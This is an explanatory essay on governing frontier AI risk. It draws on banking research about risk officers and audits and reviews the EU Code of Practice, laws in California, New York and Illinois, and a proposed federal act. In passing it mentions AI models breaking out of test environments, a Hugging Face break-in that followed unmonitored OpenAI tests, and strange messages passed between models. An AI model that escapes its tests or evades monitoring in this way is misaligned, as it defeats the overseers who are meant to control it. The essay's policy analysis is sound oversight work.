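A law that forces companies to appoint a risk officer makes a better test, because incautious companies have to appoint one too. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required US bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the law as a natural experiment. A company with $51 billion is much like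 one with $49 billion apart from the rule, so any later difference in their behaviour is hard to attribute to how cautious they already were. The study does not seem to have found a clear effect of either the committee or the officer.

A null result of this kind should concern anyone drafting a law on AI, because a company that creates a post only to comply may appoint someone it does not intend to listen to. But the result would not prove that risk officers are useless. The companies with the most to gain may have appointed one before the law required it, and regulators were watching all the companies more closely after 2008.

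Some boards not only appointed a risk officer but also set written limits on how much risk the bank could take. The AI counterpart of such a limit is a capability threshold. *Risk governance* examined US bank holding companies that adopted risk limits after regulators intervened, and found that their performance improved significantly. But well-run companies may have adopted the limits sooner, so this evidence has the same weakness as the earlier studies.

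A risk officer can also hold the title without having much influence. Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that needed rescuing in 2008. He told Parliament in 2009 that he had warned the board in 2004 that the bank was growing too fast, and had lost his job for it. HBOS denied this, and the accounting firm KPMG, which HBOS had hired to investigate, supported the bank. Whoever was right, a researcher who counted posts would have recorded a risk executive at HBOS both before and after Moore left.

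### Getting managers to listen

In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years to learn why some have influence. They studied how the risk managers formed personal connections with decision-makers and how they adopted, used and adapted their tools, which the study calls "toolmaking". Hall, Mikes and Millo describe risk managers as competing with other experts for the attention of busy executives.

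A made-up case shows why the tools matter. Every month, the head of mortgages at a bank receives and files a 60-page report from a statistical model she does not understand. A new risk manager then takes over, with the same title and reporting line as his predecessor. He replaces the report with a single page that estimates her department's losses if house prices fall by 10, 20 or 30 per cent, and lets her change the assumptions. She starts taking the page to planning meetings, arguing with him about it and calling him before she approves an unusual loan.

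Google's supply chain managers rejected more accurate forecasts for much the same reason. Connections between staff and leadership matter too. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic's safety staff messaged the chief executive directly about a worrying test result.

A study of two banks can't establish how common these patterns are, but it helps explain how a compulsory risk officer might make no measurable difference. Legislators can require a company to appoint someone and can decide whom that person reports to, but they can't require executives to find the person useful.

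A risk manager can also be too useful. One who adapts every tool to suit the head of mortgages may help her justify what she already wanted to do. This is partly why internal auditors keep their distance from the business.

### Europe copies the banks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, it assigns four responsibilities that closely follow the three lines and the board above them.

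| Responsibility | Who must hold it | Nearest equivalent in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | The executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as research or products | The mortgage department |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run that work | The chief risk officer |
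| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit | Internal audit |

The rule on support and monitoring is the most demanding because it keeps a research chief from being the only executive who monitors the risks of research. OpenAI has signed the Code, and its safety staff now report through its research organisation, so it needs another executive to hold this responsibility. It may well have one, but the Code only requires companies to assign these duties. It doesn't require them to publish the names, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework identifies only the legal entities responsible.

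Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain the assurance requirement in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. A developer must define, allocate and document responsibility for checking its risk processes, and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. It can use its own staff, outsiders or both to do the checking.

The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has indicated that it will focus on monitoring whether signatories follow the Code, and that they can expect "increased trust", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

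The Code also requires each signatory to define tiers of risk and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company has to explain its assumptions. For example, a developer whose models are at tier two for hacking might put the chance of reaching tier three at 30 per cent within three months and 70 per cent within nine. If the safeguards for tier three take six months to build, the executive in charge can see that work on them should start now.

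This is the closest legal equivalent to the forecasting that OpenAI assigned to its Preparedness team in 2023. The EU's AI Office receives the document containing the estimates, so it can compare them with what happens later. Outsiders have rarely been able to check developers' forecasts this way.

A company makes these estimates only for tiers it has already defined, so they don't cover an ability nobody has thought of. For that, the Code relies on a separate duty to look for systemic risks beyond the four it lists, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code lets the company decide who does the forecasting.

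### Three American states

US states have been less prescriptive. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. Developers already published safety frameworks, but they did not usually announce which executive owned which risk, and the states have mostly not required them to.

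| Rule | What it adds | Must particular executives own the risk? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four assigned responsibilities and a forecast of the next risk tier | Yes, though the public need not learn who they are | Published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework and an anonymous channel for warnings | No | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Apparently not | January 2027 |
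| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Apparently not | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices for ensuring that they follow their own frameworks, but each company decides who runs those practices.

The law's whistleblower channel is probably its most useful part for dealing with surprising capabilities. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report a danger anonymously. The developer must update the employee monthly on its response, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. It may not punish these employees for going to the state's attorney general instead.

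This might have done little to help an employee who saw one of OpenAI's models on the internet in May 2026. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and an engineer who happens to notice something odd may not qualify. It also requires reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. Strange messages between models would have been hard to describe that way at the time. And if reports made through the channel had reached OpenAI's directors only at the end of a quarter, the directors could have heard in late August, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

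The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, and the final version appears to omit that requirement. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

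New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident may have some of the same effect, since a company needs to know in advance who will decide whether to report. California allows 15 days. Neither deadline helps if the staff who see a problem do not recognise it. OpenAI's on-call responders saw no reason on 27 June to stop a test, so they would have been very unlikely to report it to a state government.

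Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can compare what a company promised with what its staff do, which no regulator in California or New York will routinely check. But Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer might release three between audits.

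It is also uncertain what the auditors will do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations required by OpenAI's proposed federal framework relied on methods that did not yet exist. Illinois allows until 2028 for such methods to be developed, but the White House has allowed much less time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

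### Government evaluators inside the company

Three members of the US Congress, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, have proposed going much further. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), published on 19 November, Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". The three released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act in early December.

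The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, even internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The federal AI centre could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

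Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations. MONITOR would require approval before an advanced model is released, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

Evaluators who work on site at the developer would have an advantage over those who receive a finished model, because they could hear about odd behaviour informally. They would also report it to a government official rather than to a manager with a launch date to meet. OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments gives four outside organisations similar access, but OpenAI decides how long they stay, and they cannot stop a release.

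The draft has practical problems. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Staffing could be just as hard. If each evaluator costs $250,000 a year, the federal centre's entire $10 million budget would pay for 40, or eight at each of five companies.

This arrangement has also had problems in banking, where US regulators have stationed examiners inside the largest banks for many years. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. An evaluator who sees the same researchers every day, depends on them for explanations and may want to work for their company will face similar pressures.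 Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, though some of their knowledge of each company's systems would be lost.

### Can an auditor find the unexpected?

Schuett proposes a different kind of insider, an internal audit team. When he wrote, he found no sign that any frontier developer had such a team, a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. Developers have since filled part of the gap. OpenAI's board has its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does some of a chief risk officer's work. But in late 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole.

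Surprising capabilities are the first problem on Schuett's list. He thinks an audit team could help by examining how a developer chooses its tests, because a company can't find an ability it never tests for. Auditors could ask what other companies test, attend the meetings where staff interpret the results, and object when researchers explain away a bad one. They could also try to predict later results from early ones, which would give the board an idea of how far it can rely on the tests. If a research lead threatened to fire an engineer for raising a concern, she could take the concern to the auditors without sending secrets outside the company.

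He concedes that auditors would slow the company down and that executives often find informal ways to influence them. Few people know both auditing and AI. But he argues that delay can benefit a company, and gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard. Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

A more basic objection is that auditors are trained to check whether people follow procedures, and a surprising capability is by definition one the procedures did not allow for. Staff who expect an audit may also spend their time producing tidy records. Schuett himself mentions the worry that an organisation can care more about looking well audited than about the substance of the audit.

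OpenAI's recent history supports both sides. Checking procedures would have been very valuable before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff were not using the company's monitoring software on the tests that led to it, and an auditor with a list of evaluations and a list of safeguards could have found this in an afternoon, without knowing anything about what the models would do.

But if the same auditor had checked whether anyone at OpenAI was still searching for unknown dangers, there would have been no breach to report, because the company's 2025 framework no longer required a standing search. To object, the auditor would have had to argue that the framework itself was inadequate. Schuett's version of the job allows for that, because it covers whether risk management works as well as whether staff comply with it. An auditor who wanted to keep good relations with management might still prefer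 to check only compliance.

Cost pushes companies in the same direction. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Governance audits are cheap, cause little delay and stay valid for a long time, because committees and reporting lines change slowly. Model audits are expensive, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as people find new ways to prompt the model, but they are the only ones of the three that look directly for dangerous abilities. Gomez and colleagues recommend combining all three, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for the technical work.

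The board approves the audit plan, so it can require some expensive, open-ended testing. For instance, it could give the audit team a fixed share of computing time and ask it to spend a month each year looking for abilities that nobody has listed. The auditors would probably find nothing in most years, and the board would have to keep funding the search anyway.
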